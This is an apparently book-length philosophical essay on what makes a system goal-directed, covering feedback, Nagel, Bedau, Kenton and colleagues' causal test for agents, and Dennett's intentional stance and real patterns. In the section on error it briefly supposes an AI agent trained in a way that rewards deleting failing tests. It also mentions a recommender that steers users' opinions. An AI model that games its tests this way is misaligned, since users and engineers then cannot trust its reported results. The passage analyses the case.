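One part of a clock can also use feedback even if the clock as a whole does not. *The Things We Do* describes the first documented feedback device, which Ktesibios of Alexandria made for a water clock in the third century BC. Water runs faster out of a full vessel than out of a nearly empty one, so he found a way to keep the water level constant. His device corrected the level, but nothing in the clock compared the hour it showed with the sun.

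### Taylor's criticisms

The weak point of the 1943 definition is the phrase "may be interpreted", which seems to let the observer decide whether something has a purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that it is vague, but answer that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, because someone who picks up a glass chooses the purpose and not the separate muscle contractions. That may be true of people, but it does not show that a torpedo's purpose is also a fact about the torpedo.

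The American philosopher Richard Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Almost everything ends up in some definite relation to something else. A torpedo that hits a ship, for example, also reaches a definite distance from the harbour, so we need some further reason to say that it seeks ships rather than that distance. Philosophy of Science published his criticism, a reply and his rejoinder in a single issue in 1950.

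In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener remark that he seems to object emphatically to almost everything in the original paper. Later writers remember the passage, quoted in *The Things We Do*, about a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical controls were steering it instead of a human driver.

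The man in the road has the same reason to jump aside whether a driver or mechanical controls steer the car. But a driver might be following him to return a wallet, and up to a point the car would take the same path. An observer can find out more by experiment, for instance by seeing whether the car brakes when the man stops, and this works equally well with mechanical controls. The evidence for a goal can therefore be the same in both cases, but Taylor disputed whether it is evidence of the same thing. In his rejoinder he said that behaviour is purposeful only if the thing that behaves desires some goal and believes, perhaps without ever having thought about it, that the behaviour will bring the goal about.

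He added that the feedback theory was not new, since Perry's 1917 paper *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had already discussed it with the thermostat as an example. Perry himself provisionally defined a purposeful action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's *expectation*. Like Taylor's, his definition requires a mind, or at least something that functions as one.

### Looking for what is not there

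Taylor also objected that people pursue things that do not exist. Someone may search a drawer for matches when there are none in the house. The search is as purposeful as any other, but no matches exist to be correlated with the searcher's hand or to send it signals.

The objection defeats the 1943 wording, which treats a goal as a relation to another object, but the theory can be reworded to avoid it. Even a thermostat set to 20 degrees receives no signal from its goal, because the 20-degree room does not exist yet. It compares a temperature reading with the setting, and both of those exist. A feedback theorist can therefore put the specification of the goal inside the system and say that the search ends when something matches it.

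That raises the question of what the specification is. The person at the drawer would stop on finding matches, but also on finding an empty box that looked full. If the goal were whatever ends the search, the empty box would satisfy it. A defender can reply that the person would open the box and start searching again. This helps, but it requires more than a thermostat's feedback, because the searcher has to be able to discover that stopping was a mistake. A language-model agent looking for a fault in a sound program sometimes does something similar when it announces that it has found the fault, runs a test and goes back to looking.

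### The marble in the bowl

Ernest Nagel tried to say what all such systems have in common without mentioning minds or signals. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Nagel's two conditions. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. Nagel's example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks, the kidneys remove more water, and if it sweats, the muscles release more.

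A marble in a bowl meets both conditions, since it reaches the bottom from any side and comes back if someone nudges it, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel saw that his conditions hold for nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, and that a concept that applied to all of them would distinguish nothing. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reports him saying that even all of classical mechanics can be put into the language of purposes, by using principles on which some quantity takes an extreme value. The pendulum clock raises a different problem for the conditions. If someone jogs its pendulum, the swing soon settles back to its usual width, so the clock is persistent about the width of its swing but not about the time.

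Nagel's repair was to require independent variables. In a shallow round bowl of radius R, a marble of mass m at a small distance x from the bottom feels a restoring force of about

F = −mgx/R.

The laws of nature fix F once x is given. But he thought that in a system with a goal, any value of one variable must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. If the thermostat's wire is unhooked, the boiler can be on or off at any room temperature.

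Bedau replies by describing several pendulums, none of which has a goal. One hangs from a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the local temperature, so two independent variables govern the system. Another has a steel bob with a magnet under it, so two independent forces bring the bob back. In a third, the number of cars on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of the band, which makes the causes remote and complicated.

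Nagel later improved the repair by requiring that the system's own organization, and not the laws of nature alone, match the restoring force to the disturbance. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If the governor is unhitched from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau objects that the same holds of the marble, because if the bowl is smashed, its restoring force no longer balances the disturbance either. But the cases differ somewhat, since the unhitched governor and the engine both still work and are only disconnected, whereas the smashed bowl leaves no restoring force at all. The 1943 classification excludes the marble for a different reason: its behaviour is passive, because the push that displaced it supplies the energy for its return. Bedau says only in a brief note that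 definitions by internal features such as feedback face similar difficulties.

His own explanation is that the marble's return is of no value to anything. If an animal had an organ of balance built like a marble in a bowl, the same motion would serve a goal, because it would be good for the animal. He means this as a necessary condition, not a complete definition, and he allows that it may be enough for someone to have *intended* the behaviour to be of value. He needs that allowance to cover cases such as a torpedo that circles round and homes in on the submarine that fired it. This benefits nobody aboard, but the crew would be right to say that the torpedo was after them. They can tell what it is heading for from its steering, without knowing the value or intention that explains why anyone built it.

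### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

A more recent definition excludes the marble by considering a system's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation, rather than only its output. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it does not block the pipe *in order to* stop the water. They consider this an advantage over definitions based on how well a goal summarizes a system's actual behaviour, which might attribute a goal to the rock.

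Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two probabilities change places, and a mouse that is after cheese will start to go left. It will also change direction if the cheese stays put but the ice usually sends it the wrong way. A mouse that always turned right out of habit would do neither.

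Such experiments can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it stands. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

### The test on a thermostat

Kenton and colleagues use the thermostat as a borderline case. Their procedure, applied to it in full, would run as follows:

1. Choose the variables and a way to measure and set each. Here they are the switch, the temperature of the room a little later, and the comfort of the people in it.
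2. Distinguish each variable from its *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on the others. Forcing the switch on for one evening changes a value. Replacing the heater with a cooler changes a mechanism, namely the way the temperature depends on the switch.
3. Make that replacement, change nothing else, allow time for a response, and look at the mechanism of the switch. It is the same as before. Below 20 degrees the thermostat still switches on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent.
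4. Repeat the experiment with the designers included in the system. If they know about the cooler, they will build a thermostat that switches on *above* 20 degrees. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.
5. Disconnect the switch, so that it affects nothing, and repeat the fourth step. The designers now have no reason to prefer one rule to another. If they changed the rule all the same, they were not changing it for the sake of its effects.
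6. Reconnect the switch, but make comfort independent of the temperature, say by giving everybody heated clothes. If the designers no longer respond to the cooler, temperature was a means and comfort was the end.

The third step shows how far this definition departs from the feedback theory. A thermostat corrects its output by running the boiler longer when somebody opens a window, but it never changes its rule, so it is not an agent under this definition. Kenton and colleagues argue that when a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the resulting program generally is not, because its policy is fixed. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

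A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its numerical settings do not change while it works, but if somebody rewires its tools so that the command for saving a file deletes it, the agent may notice the missing file and use another command from then on. One can also just tell it about the change, which Kenton and colleagues note is possible with people. The agent has not adapted if its policy is the fixed procedure that turns any text into a next step, but its way of choosing commands has adapted if the record of the run so far is part of the agent.

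| System | Negative feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Adapts its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum clock | No | Yes, about its swing but not about the time | No |
| Radio-controlled clock | Yes | Yes | Only with its designers |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Only with its designers |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes, within limits | Often, if the record of its run belongs to it |
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes | No |

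Later work has used the same kind of intervention to infer what an agent must have learned about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) includes a simulation of a doctor who treats patients with two diseases that the investigator cannot observe. The investigator intervenes, for instance by curing one of the diseases throughout the population, and records how the doctor's treatments change. These changes revealed how the diseases were distributed and which caused which. The method identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the doctor was fairly careless and chose at random whenever a wrong choice would do little enough harm. In 2025 Jonathan Richens, who had worked on both papers, and several colleagues extended the argument to agents that pursue goals over many steps. They proved that if such an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals in surroundings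 it can fully observe, its choices contain a model of how those surroundings respond to its actions.

These results give some support to the view that goals are more than a manner of speaking, since adapting well to many changes requires something of the agent itself. They do not show that the agent has a separate inner part that serves as a map. The investigator recovers information implicit in the agent's whole pattern of choices. It remains an open question whether such a pattern amounts to having beliefs, though Dennett would say that it does, in a modest way, even for a thermostat.

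### What the investigator has to choose

One choice is which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal is "frame-dependent". If the list of variables omits comfort, the procedure will label temperature as something the designers want for its own sake, but if comfort is included, temperature becomes a means. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the description is. In one common design for a learning program, a part called the actor chooses actions and another called the critic predicts how much reward each will bring. A detailed description treats these as two agents, with the actor following the critic's advice and the critic trying to make that advice accurate. A coarser description treats them as one agent seeking reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

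The choice of what to include in the system matters as much, as the thermostat and its designers show, and the procedure doesn't specify how much to include. A frog that snaps at pellets may never learn to stop, but if its pond were full of poisonous pellets, a population of frogs might stop doing so over many generations. The frog and natural selection together could therefore pass the test even if the frog alone fails it. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure also assigns all their decisions to a single agent, though nobody would group them that way. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a flaw to fix.

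Applying Nagel's phrase "within limits" requires an unstated decision about which disturbances count. A thermostat can correct for an open window but not a cut wire, and a radio-controlled clock can correct for a push to its hands but not a flat battery. Nobody adapts to every change in the effects of their actions either, least of all to changes they have had no chance to notice.

These choices don't make goals a matter of opinion, just as choosing a capacity doesn't make Cummins' functions a matter of opinion. Once the choices are made, anyone can repeat the experiment, and the result can contradict what the system's makers intended. Engineers once proposed that an article recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not help it reach its aim. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model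 is built from records of past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to articles will alter the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. By their test, the system may then be steering opinions, although its makers chose the design to prevent this. Bedau gives another reason not to treat goals as wholly dependent on an observer. Undiscovered forms of life surely exist, and they have goals in which nobody has taken an interest.

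### Deviation and error

Feedback provides an obvious measure of falling short, the distance between the present state and the goal, but it does not follow that a system with feedback can get things wrong. Suppose a thermostat's dial slips, so that it points to 20 while the device holds the room at 16. The thermostat is persistent and plastic about 16 degrees, so by Nagel's conditions 16 is its goal, and it reaches it. Bedau raises this as a general difficulty, since a defective system counts as reaching another goal rather than failing to reach its own.

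The overshooting clock is a harder case for this view. With k at 2.5 it approaches no state at all, so there is no state for it to fall short of, although it is plainly a bad clock. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that a machine that swings ever more widely past its light misses the goal, but that standard comes from outside the feedback, because they began by supposing that somebody designed the machine to hit the light. The standard for their patient also comes from outside the feedback, since they know what he is aiming at because someone has asked him to lift the glass.

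The causal definition has the same problem. The proof that its procedure finds the right goals assumes that every agent always chooses the best available action. A confused mouse that wanted cheese but reliably ran from it would count as wanting to avoid cheese.

Including the creation process does offer a standard of error, though Kenton and colleagues do not use it this way. One could say that a device is wrong where its makers would have made it differently had they known the facts. The designers of the thermostat above the radiator would have moved it or changed its rule, and a clockmaker who learned that the pendulum was 14 millimetres longer than intended would have shortened it. This standard separates error from mere deviation, but only by appealing to makers and histories, which the feedback theory was meant to avoid. It also gives a strange result for an agent whose training happened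 to reward deleting failing tests. The same training, repeated with full knowledge of what deletion does to the score, would produce the same habit, so the deletion is not an error by the standard of the training process. It counts as an error only relative to the intentions of the engineers or the user.

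## Dennett's view: stances and real patterns

The feedback theory looks for a system's goal in how it responds to disturbances, whereas Dennett starts with someone who has to predict what the system will do next. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines a person playing chess against a computer. The person could try to predict the computer's moves from three standpoints, or *stances*.

From the physical stance, the player would predict the machine's move by applying the laws of nature to its physical state, following every current through every circuit. That would work in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

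From the design stance, the player would ignore the physics and assume that each part works as designed. Someone who has the program can predict the machine's move by following the instructions. Depending on how detailed the player's description is, the parts may be transistors, units that multiply and divide, or larger units that propose strategies and test their consequences. These predictions fail if the machine breaks down, and in Dennett's view only the physical stance can predict a breakdown.

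By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still use the intentional stance, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. Work out what information it has, such as the positions of the pieces and perhaps its opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.
3. Work out its goals and their relative importance, such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence.
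4. Find the most reasonable legal move for an agent with that information and those goals, and predict that the computer will make it.
5. If it does something else, reconsider its information and goals before concluding that it is less rational than it seemed.

The intentional stance often can't single out a chess computer's next move, but it rules out most of the legal ones. It also assumes more than the design stance does, namely that the computer is well designed as well as in working order.

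Dennett calls the computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires, but adds that the predictions would be the same if we called them "Intentional whatnots". He says the choice of stance is pragmatic. The same person can treat the computer as an agent when playing against it, as a designed system when improving it and as a physical object when repairing it. He also says a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. That sounds like Searle's view that goals in machines are observer-relative, but Dennett later put the point differently.

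### What it takes to have a belief

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. On this view, a system really believes that it is raining if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. What the system is made of could not show that it only seemed to believe this.

Dennett's basic rule for applying the method is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. It ought to believe the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience, and it ought to want what is good for it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false rumour because he correctly believes that Jones told it to him and that Jones is usually well informed.

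A lectern is an apparent counterexample to this theory, because we could correctly predict that it will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew it would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power. A stance also has to predict behaviour successfully. If astrology did this for some people, there would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none.

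Dennett's limiting case is a thermostat, to which he is willing to grant about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He points out that even this is too generous, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. All it can believe is that something is too much one way or the other. Engineers could give it eyes to spot shivering people, let it buy its own fuel, and teach it enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg will be cold in December. Each addition would make it harder to imagine the device doing any other job, and so would give its states a more definite meaning. Dennett thinks that humans lie further along the same scale and that there is no "magic moment" at which real representation begins.

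### The Martians

If a clever enough engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance, a clever enough being could predict people without it too. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict everything we do from physics. This would seem to imply that we have beliefs only relative to observers as limited as we are.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, they could predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Martians who don't see this don't know what the different movements have in common.

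Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, who both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

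This answers Nozick only if the Martians fail to notice the pattern. They could calculate what the market would do after each of a million finger movements, and might notice that the result hardly varied. But they would then have discovered the pattern that people describe by saying that the broker wanted to buy the shares. The example therefore supports the claim that such a regularity exists, whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions, but it does not explain what makes a regularity real.

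### Bar codes and compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approaches that question through six pictures, labelled A to F. Each has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to make five black bars, then added varying amounts of random noise. In D the bars are almost perfect. A and C each have 25 per cent noise, in different places, and the bars are still visible. In F the noise hides them completely.

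Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for the colour of each dot. This verbatim record, or *bit map*, works for any picture, but for D it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the few dots that depart from them. Dennett draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, even if nobody can find that description.

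How much noise a pattern can survive depends on how well one encodes the exceptions. It takes 10 bits to say which of 900 dots is an exception, so listing exceptions one at a time saves nothing once a tenth of the dots are wrong. But there are better codes. If noise reverses a proportion *p* of the dots at random, the shortest code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

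| Dots reversed | Exceptions | Listed one by one | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

Describing the bars adds a few dozen bits to each figure. At 25 per cent noise, the bars are therefore still a real pattern, though a sender would need a good code to save any bits by describing them. At 50 per cent, they are not a pattern in the data, even though the program began by printing them.

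A pattern can also be real but hard to see. Dennett points out that if someone grouped the dots of a slightly noisy picture into fours and wrote each group as a single character, the result would look random to almost anyone. Creatures with other senses might find patterns in it that we miss. Knowledge also affects which patterns people see. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed randomly.

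### The Game of Life

A universe whose physics is completely known is a good place to test whether large-scale patterns are real. The mathematician John Conway invented one called the Game of Life. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every tick of the clock, one rule decides what each cell does next:

- If exactly two of its neighbours are on, it stays as it is.
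- If exactly three are on, it will be on.
- Otherwise, it will be off.

Three cells in a row become three in a column, then three in a row again, and alternate like this forever. A group of five cells called a *glider* returns to its original shape every four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. The rule makes no reference to gliders, and no cell ever moves. But someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in 400 ticks, as long as nothing gets in its path, without working out any of the cell states in between. Another arrangement, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

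Mathematicians have shown that such parts can form a general-purpose computer. Dennett cites an estimate that a version able to copy itself would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across. The computer could play chess against itself. An observer who recognized this could predict what it would do by working out White's best move, instead of tracking trillions of cells. The prediction might fail, because the chess program may play badly or a stray glider may wreck the machine. Predicting from the rule alone would never fail, but nobody could do it by hand.

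Nothing about the cells in this universe is hidden, but an observer who sees the chess game knows something that isn't obvious from the rule and the starting position. Dennett thinks people who interpret one another's behaviour are in the same situation.

### Two interpreters

Different observers can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is so easy to use that he can place more bets, and is getting just as rich. Dennett accepts both patterns as real.

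Suppose Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Dennett says, Brown need not have understood her better, because he may have been wrong on other occasions, such as when he predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Both interpretations could be about equally reliable over the long run but fail in different places, with no pattern in the failures that would let either man improve his interpretation. Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then settle which beliefs Ella really had.

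Many readers will find this hard to accept about a suicide. Dennett admits that in the last seconds the evidence would have swung towards Brown, and that a detailed enough study of her brain might have predicted the act much earlier. He replies that such a study would have used the physical or design stance. That is a fair reply if the question is which interpretation is the better general guide to Ella. But whether she intended to die is a question about one occasion, and it is odd to answer that her intention might count as noise.

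People can therefore choose whether to use the intentional stance, how much detail and error to accept, and which interpretation to use when several do equally well. They cannot choose whether an interpretation predicts what happens, how often it fails, or whether it shortens the record. Dennett writes that the decision to adopt the stance is free, but the facts about its success or failure "are perfectly objective". If neither of two interpretations is better, that is also an objective fact.

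### Does a thermostat's goal save any bits?

Dennett's definition compares a description with the bit map, but a simple example shows that a choice between stances requires another comparison. Suppose that two people both have a record of a room's temperature at 1,000 moments, and one of them wants to tell the other at which of those moments the heater was on. Sending the on-off readings one by one takes 1,000 bits. But the heater nearly always followed the rule "it switches on below 20 degrees". If it takes 50 bits to state the rule and the heater broke it ten times, and each exception takes 10 bits, the whole message takes

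50 + (10 × 10) = 150 bits.

The sender could instead say that the device *wants* the room to be at 20 degrees and that turning on the heater warms the room. The receiver could then work out that a rational agent would turn the heater on below 20 degrees. Suppose the goal takes 40 bits and the fact about the heater takes 20. The exceptions still take 100, so the whole message takes 160 bits. This is far less than 1,000, so "it wants 20 degrees" describes a real pattern by Dennett's definition. But the rule describes the same pattern in fewer bits, so the example gives no reason to prefer the intentional stance to the design stance.

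The result can change if a system has many ways of reaching its goal. Suppose a controller also opens windows, lowers blinds and starts fans. With *n* such devices and a separate rule for each, the rules take 50*n* bits. The intentional description states the goal only once, so it takes 40 + 20*n* bits and is shorter as soon as there are two devices. With the intentional description, the receiver can also predict when the controller will use a newly installed fan by knowing only what the fan does.

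This calculation assumes that the receiver already knows how rational agents behave. If explaining that takes another 300 bits, the intentional description takes 340 + 20*n* bits and becomes shorter only when there are at least twelve devices. So which description is shortest depends partly on what sender and receiver share. This dependence is limited, because a theorem about description length shows that changing from one general-purpose language to another never adds more than the fixed length of a translation manual. That length hardly matters when describing a person's behaviour over many years, but it could easily exceed the 10 bits that separate the two descriptions of a thermostat.

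### Bennett's condition

The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) makes a similar comparison, without the arithmetic, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He proposes that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. A simple link between stimulus and movement explains all of this behaviour, so we need not say that the creature wants food. Another animal runs, swims, climbs and kills in response to various smells and sounds, and these episodes have in common only that they tend to get it food. Saying that it wants food explains what unites them and lets us predict that it will dig if the food is underground.

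Thermostats do not have beliefs under this condition, although Bennett grants that they show the bare outline of what he is looking for. He also advises Dennett to drop the word "stance" because it suggests that anyone may attribute beliefs to anything, which makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is.

Dennett replied that these are only differences of degree. One theorist may regard what another calls a unifying concept, such as getting food, as shorthand for a long list of automatic responses. That is true, and the controller with twelve devices could contain only twelve separate rules. But a difference of degree can still matter. Bennett's condition explains why most people feel it is wrong to credit a thermostat with beliefs, and Dennett could adopt it without saying exactly where beliefs begin.

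### Mistakes at the lemonade stand

People are not perfectly rational, which is awkward for a theory that attributes to them the beliefs they ought to have. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little in change. The natural explanation is that he isn't very good at sums yet, which could not be true of a perfectly rational agent. Nobody concludes that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is trying to cheat.

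Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. One, which he calls the hard line, is that people rarely depart from rationality, and that when they do, we cannot coherently say what they believe. Stich answers that we can coherently say what a man believes when he has miscalculated his bank balance. He also argues that evolution cannot guarantee rational beliefs. An animal that once became ill after eating something may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

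On the soft line, we start from perfect rationality, then look for the imperfect version that best predicts a particular person. Stich thinks this is better but that the ideal of perfect rationality adds nothing. He suggests that we measure other people against ourselves, which is why we easily understand mistakes we might make and are baffled by stranger ones. Dennett had doubts about building error into the theory, and compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. But he accepted that people learn a good deal about human weakness from experience, and maintained that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality.

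The lemonade stand example gives some support to both sides. To conclude that the boy is bad at sums, we have to assume that he wants to give the right change and knows what the coins are worth, so we still treat him as mostly rational. But if he always makes a mistake when he carries a digit, the best description of him will include that mistake. The mistake would then be part of the pattern, like the order Brown found in what Jones treated as noise, and we would learn of it by studying the boy rather than by asking what he ought to do.

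### Instrumentalist or realist?

An instrumentalist about beliefs thinks that talk of beliefs is only a tool for prediction. Dennett sometimes described himself that way, and called beliefs "idealized fictions" in a system for predicting action. Stich objects that this view does not fit our idea of a responsible person. Dennett admitted that we would be startled to learn that some people were flesh-and-blood puppets controlled by Martians. Stich asks why this would startle us, since a puppet that behaves like a person is just as predictable from the intentional stance.

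Dennett could answer that the discovery would change which predictions were best. If the puppet ducked when only its Martian operator had seen a brick coming, the belief about the brick would be the Martian's. But an operator could make the puppet respond only to what a person in its place would see. Its behaviour would then not reveal the operator, and the objection stands. Most people would still want to know what was happening inside the puppet before they blamed it for anything.

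By 1991 Dennett was calling his view a "mild realism". He compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are indispensable for calculating how an object will move even though they are not physical parts of it. Critics of this comparison disagreed about centres of gravity themselves. Peter Smith thought they were obviously useful fictions, while Fred Dretske was a realist about them. Dennett suggests that the serious question is whether an abstraction is a good one. He contrasts the centre of gravity with his own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as precisely defined but has no scientific use.

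Dennett places himself in the middle of five positions on whether beliefs are real. Jerry Fodor holds that they are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists in the brain, as something like sentences. Donald Davidson thinks that different descriptions of someone's beliefs differ only as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do, without really disagreeing. Dennett thinks that such descriptions can make different predictions and still be equally good. Richard Rorty thinks that the pattern exists only from the observer's point of view. Dennett replies that people can win bets by predicting one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires, while astrologers make money only by selling their predictions. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace beliefs with something better. Dennett considers this possible but unlikely, since a more accurate description could be too cumbersome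 to use.

Much of the dispute disappears if one separates the pattern in people's behaviour from whatever produces it. In *True Believers*, Dennett distinguishes two claims that he says are easy to confuse. The first, which he regards as beyond doubt, is that there is a real pattern in what people do. The second is that a matching pattern in their brains produces it, which he thinks may well turn out to be true in some form but is far from certain. He also insists that such patterns have effects. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts this better than the colour of the lettering does. Dennett leaves the choice between "instrumentalism" and "realism" to anyone who still finds the labels helpful.

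### A machine that looks up every answer

If beliefs depend only on patterns in behaviour, two systems that would behave alike in every situation must have the same beliefs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine meant to show that this is wrong. Its programmers write a sensible reply to everything a person could type at the start of a one-hour conversation. They then do the same for everything the person could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only has to find the conversation so far in its memory and print the stored reply. It would talk as sensibly as anyone, but Block thinks it plainly has no intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

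A machine that conversed by looking up memorized replies could not exist. Even if the other person made only fifty remarks, with a thousand possibilities for each, its memory would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), defends the conclusion that no memorizing machine could pass such a test. Dennett makes a related point about brains. Small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so anything with a person's range of abilities must represent the world in some compact and general way.

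This makes good behaviour strong evidence of the right kind of processing. But Block can reply that he was asking what intelligence *is*, and that even an impossible machine can show that two ideas differ. *Behaviorism and psychologism* therefore accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language shows this, not its inner workings. For example, the machine would have nothing to say once the hour was over. Block could, however, extend the limit to two hours or a hundred years, because a bigger table could cover any such limit.

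Compression does not settle the matter either. Dennett's definition concerns the machine's behaviour, which has a short description, namely that the machine answers sensibly. This is true even though its memory is a bit map of every conversation, which may be why it seems so stupid. Dennett therefore has to credit the machine with beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside it. Adding a condition seems better, and he would give up little by doing so, since his own argument implies that every real system with such behaviour would meet it.

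### Whether a pattern needs a perceiver

Dennett says that a pattern is by definition "a candidate for pattern recognition", and he speaks of a loose but unbreakable link between patterns and observers. A pattern can still exist unobserved, just as a thing can be visible without anyone looking at it, because Dennett's definition requires only that a shorter description exist. Searle counts a feature as intrinsic, rather than observer-relative, if it could exist even if there had never been any minds, and the regularity in the heater's record passes that test. Searle would answer that this is a regularity in switching and not a desire, since a desire has to be about something. So Dennett and Searle disagree more about what a goal is than about whether patterns need perceivers.

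James Ladyman and Don Ross loosened the link with observers further in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They hold that to exist is to be a real pattern, and they require only that some physically possible device, not necessarily a human observer, could use the pattern to make predictions. They also require, roughly, that we would lose track of something in the world without the pattern. This second requirement would exclude a thermostat's desire for 20 degrees, because anyone who knows the thermostat's rule can predict its behavior at least as well without attributing the desire to it.

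Tyler Millhouse has proposed measuring the simplicity of the interpretation too. To say that a physical system carries out a computation, we need a scheme that matches its physical states to steps in the computation, and in his view the simplest scheme is the best. One could treat the leaves of a tree as playing chess, but only with a scheme so long that it contained the whole game.

Some writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have drawn a more radical conclusion from Dennett: calling a system an agent means only that somebody finds it useful to model it as one, so no observer-independent fact makes it an agent. Dennett's early remarks suggest this reading, but his later work does not support it. How well a model predicts does not depend on a particular person's time and knowledge, even though its usefulness to that person does. A system that reliably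 finds new ways around obstacles to some result will do so however its engineers describe it.

### The four devices

For Dennett, the pendulum clock calls for the design stance. We can predict what it will show at three o'clock without knowing what is inside it, and saying that it wants to tell the time adds as little as attributing desires to the lectern. If the clock loses ten minutes a day, that prediction fails, and we need the physical stance and the length of the pendulum to predict the error. We call the error a malfunction because we assumed the clock was for telling the time, and Dennett traces that assumption to the purposes of the people who make and use the clock.

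The radio-controlled clock is only slightly more like an agent. If someone moves its hands, we can predict that it will be right again by morning, but we can predict this as well from "it resets itself every night" as from "it wants to be right".

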